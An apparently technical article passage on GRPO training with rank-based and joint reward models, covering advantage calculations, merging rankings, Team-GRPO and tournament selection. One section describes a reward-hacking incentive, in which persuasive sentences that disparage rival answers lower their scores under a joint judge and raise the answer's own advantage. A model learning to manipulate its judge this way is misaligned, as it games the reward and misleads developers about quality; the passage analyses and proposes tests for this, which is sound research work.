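$$s_i = \frac{M - k_i}{M - 1}$$

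Four answers then get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever the quality of the answers.

Replacing scores with ranks helps when a scorer gives one answer an extreme value. In GRPO, scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and −20 would produce advantages of about +0.59, +0.58, +0.57 and −1.73, which hardly distinguish the top three. Ranks restore the distinction, but they don't show that the last answer was far worse than the others. They also don't stop GRPO from magnifying small differences between nearly tied answers.

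For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the rank adds a bonus to the correctness score $c_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$s_i = c_i + \tau \tanh\left(\frac{M}{k_i} - 1\right)$$

The tanh function keeps the bonus below $\tau$, which Niu and colleagues set to 0.1. With four answers, the bonuses are 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0, which are too small for a wrong answer to score higher than a correct one.

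The bonus matters most when all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong. Rewards based on correctness alone are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Niu and colleagues found that late in ordinary GRPO training, fewer than 40% of prompts produced a mix of correct and wrong answers.

But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a small bonus. In a group of four correct answers, the last-ranked one would get an advantage of about −1.35 whatever the value of $\tau$, because $\tau$ cancels. Training would then push the model away from a correct solution. To prevent this, Niu and colleagues keep the advantage of a correct answer at or above −0.001 and that of a wrong answer at or below +0.001.

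### How much came from the joint ranker?

The version with correctness and ranks raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.6% to 65.9%, while ordinary GRPO reached 62.9%. On two logic benchmarks, it scored 64.8% and GRPO scored 54.3%. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 5,025 tokens against 6,567, partly because the framework ranks correct answers by length before applying the ranking model's order.

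These results combine ranks, a length rule, limits on the advantages and a new ranking model. Two smaller experiments also used ranks taken from ordinary pointwise scores, which helps to isolate the effect of reading answers together:

| Reward | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) | Writing (Qwen3-1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rewards | 31.3% | 72.9 and 73.1 |
| Ranks from pointwise scores | 31.9% | 73.6 and 74.7 |
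| Ranks from the joint ranking model | 32.1% | 81.3 |

The two numbers in the writing column come from two pointwise reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and URM. In mathematics, switching to ranks added 0.6 points, and using the joint ranker added another 0.2. The joint ranker was better on three of the seven benchmarks in that average and worse on four, so the 0.2-point gain is no sign of a real difference.

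The writing result is far larger, at 6.6 points above the better of the two pointwise models, and is the strongest for a joint ranker in any of these training experiments. Skywork and URM were existing general-purpose reward models, while Niu and colleagues built the ranking model's training data for this project from ranked answers by models of different sizes. A pointwise model trained on the same rankings might have closed much of the gap. An automatic critic graded the writing, so some of the gain could also come from training data that happened to match the kind of writing the critic scores highly.

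### Merging ranks from separate lists

The ranking model takes only four answers at a time, so Niu and colleagues have to merge two rankings for each group of eight. They place correct answers above wrong ones, and shorter correct answers above longer ones when they fall into different length bands. For answers still tied after these rules, the only remaining basis for ordering is each answer's rank within its set of four.

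An answer's rank within its half depends on which other answers are in that half. If the four best of the eight answers all land in the same half, the fourth-best ranks last there and ties with the worst answer, which ranks last in the other half. This happens in about 3% of random splits, but milder errors are common. Even if the ranking model made no mistakes within a half, merging by rank alone would leave four of the 16 pairs that span the two halves tied and put about 1.7 in the wrong order on average.

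Placing the same reference answer in both halves could improve the merging, because the stronger half would have more answers ranked above the reference. A pointwise model could also help by splitting the answers into halves of similar strength before the joint ranker scores them.

Scores from a joint model with a score head would have the same problem, because the constant may differ between the two lists. Subtracting each list's mean before merging would remove the constants, but also any real difference in quality between the halves.

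### When an answer changes its groupmates' scores

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as a baseline, which is neutral when each answer is scored alone because one answer can't affect another's reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when answers are scored jointly and can affect each other's rewards.

Their result uses two quantities. The own value of an answer, $\mathrm{own}(y)$, is the reward it can expect for itself. Its external effect, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$, is the total reward its groupmates can expect when $y$ is in the group. For groups of $K$ answers, Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO, without division by the standard deviation, trains on average as if the reward for $y$ were

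$$\mathrm{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y)$$

up to a constant factor. The true gradient of the group's average reward would have a plus sign and a weight of 1 on the second term. GRPO therefore rewards an answer for lowering its groupmates' rewards.

With $K = 4$, the formula follows from rearranging the advantage of the first answer:

$$r_1 - \frac{r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4}{4} = \frac{3}{4}\left(r_1 - \frac{r_2+r_3+r_4}{3}\right)$$

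If the first answer changes the other three rewards, a third of the total change counts against it. Take two possible answers that would each earn a reward of 1. Answer X raises each groupmate's reward by 0.2, and answer Y lowers each by 0.2:

| | Own reward | Total effect on the other three | Value under GRPO | Value to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Y | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

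GRPO favours Y, although the group as a whole does better with X and the two answers earn the same reward themselves.

Gao and colleagues tested this with rewards for giving varied answers and for matching a range of opinions. In one experiment, the goal was for a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of survey answers in a given country. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method reduced the error to 0.08. In a simpler setting, all 12 runs with an exact theoretical prediction ended very close to it.

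### What this implies for joint reward models

The experiments didn't include joint reward models, so applying the theorem to them is an inference. The theorem assumes that an answer's reward depends on which other answers are in its group but not on their positions. A causal joint scorer violates this assumption for any particular order. If the order is random, though, the average score over orders satisfies it, and GRPO's expected update depends only on that average, so the theorem still applies. Listing answers in the order they finished would not be random, because shorter answers would tend to come first.

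Rewards based only on ranks avoid the sign problem. Without ties, the ranks of four answers always give rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which add up to 2. Any gain for one answer is therefore a loss for the others, and an answer's external effect is 2 minus its own value. Substituting this into the formula gives 4/3 of the answer's own value, plus a constant that has no effect. GRPO then trains in the same direction with a slightly larger step. The same is true of win rates within the group.

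Adding the same amount to every score also leaves the advantages in GRPO unchanged. If including one answer raises all four scores by 0.5, including its own, the group mean rises by 0.5 too. This is useful for a joint model trained on comparisons, because the common level of its scores has no meaning. If that level did measure the group's overall quality, GRPO would ignore that information.

Effects that change only the rivals' scores are a problem because they also change an answer's advantage. Suppose the sentence in the earlier example, which claims that all other approaches are mistaken, lowers the score of each later answer in the list by 0.3 but leaves its own answer's score unchanged. In a random order, an average of 1.5 of the three rivals come later, so the rivals lose 0.45 in total. The mean score of the four answers falls by about 0.11, and the answer's advantage rises by the same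 amount before any division by the standard deviation.

Larger groups might not help. The weight $1/(K-1)$ on each of the other responses shrinks as the group grows, but the number of other responses grows at the same rate. If a sentence lowers the score of every later response by 0.3, GRPO still counts the average reduction across all the other responses.

The same mechanism can reward good answers. A correct solution that exposes an error in another answer justifiably lowers that answer's score and gets some extra credit. The incentive is harmful if persuasive text can lower other answers' scores without exposing a real fault. Developers could test for this by inserting persuasive sentences into otherwise unchanged answers and measuring how the other scores move. Converting joint scores to ranks would limit the damage, because lowering another answer's score would matter only if it changed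 the order.

### Team-GRPO and its limits

Gao and colleagues propose a correction called Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group. Write $R(G)$ for the total reward of the group and $R(G \setminus y_i)$ for the total reward of the other answers when they are scored without $y_i$. The advantage is

$$A_i = R(G) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(G \setminus y_i)$$

For rewards built from pairwise distances between answers, this takes only a little extra arithmetic. A judge that reads the whole set has to score the group again with each answer left out, which adds $K$ calls, so a group of four answers needs five calls instead of one. That would probably be manageable with a fast score head, but it would add a lot of computation for a judge like GRRM that writes an analysis each time.

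Team-GRPO would also fail with rank rewards because it maximises the group's total reward, which ranks keep constant. The total is always 2 for four ranked answers and 1.5 for three, so every answer's advantage is $2 - \frac{4}{3} \times 1.5 = 0$ and the model learns nothing.

Each list of joint scores includes an arbitrary constant. Ordinary GRPO cancels it by subtracting the mean, but Team-GRPO doesn't, so it could train the language model to write whatever happens to raise the constant. Team-GRPO would also reward an answer for raising the other answers' scores, as a poor decoy might. That makes sense when the goal is a varied set of answers, but someone training a chatbot usually wants each answer rewarded for its own quality.

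For that goal, Gao and colleagues give another version, which compares an answer's reward with the rewards the other answers in its group get when scored without it. This removes the incentive to lower the other answers' scores, but it needs the same extra calls and again brings back the arbitrary constant. Subtracting a reference answer's score from every score in the same list would remove the constant but make the input longer. Nobody appears to have tried this combination with a joint reward model.

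### Choosing from more answers than fit in a list

Best-of-N selection avoids these incentive problems because it doesn't train the model that generates the responses. Yang, Cheng and colleagues report that using GRRM to choose among translations improved quality even after the translator had been trained with GRPO. But joint models have been tested mostly on lists of up to four responses, and a developer may want to choose the best of 16 or more.

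One option is a knockout tournament, as in *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), where a judge compares two answers at a time and sends the winner to the next round. With 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons over four rounds. Niu and colleagues' model ranks four answers at a time, so it needs only five rankings over two rounds.

In the earlier video example, the prompt is 12,000 tokens and each answer is 200. Scoring five lists of four takes 64,000 tokens, or 16,000 with the prompt cached. A single list of 16 would take 15,200, so caching removes nearly all of the extra processing. The rounds still have to run one after another.

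Errors build up over the rounds. The joint Molmo2 model picked the best of four video answers 50.7% of the time. If it kept that accuracy in both rounds, the best of 16 answers would win about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. The second round would probably be harder, since each of the four finalists has already beaten three other answers. Missing the best answer may matter little, though, if the one that beat it is nearly as good.

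A knockout tournament adds nothing with pointwise scores, because the highest-scoring answer wins under any draw. With joint scores, the draw and the order within each list can change the winner. A knockout also finds only a winner, while GRPO needs a reward for every answer. Yang, Cheng and colleagues note that pairwise judges need a larger tournament to produce a full set of rewards, which they consider too much computation for training.

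The other option is to use two stages, as search engines do. A pointwise model scores all 16 answers, and a joint model compares the top four. In the video example, this takes about 28,000 tokens if the first stage shares the prompt among its answers. The joint model can't reuse the pointwise model's cache because their weights differ, so it has to process the video again.

Using the joint model only on answers that pass the first stage applies side-by-side comparison where it should help most, among strong answers that are hard to separate. However, the system can't find the best answer more often than the first stage keeps it. If the first stage keeps the best answer 80% of the time, and the joint model picks it in 60% of those cases, the system finds it 48% of the time. The first stage is most likely to drop answers that look unimpressive alone, such as a correct solution with no explanation,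 and the joint model then can't compare them with the confident but wrong answers that were kept instead. Keeping eight answers instead of four would lose fewer of them, but the second stage would then need either a longer list than the joint model was tested on or another knockout round.
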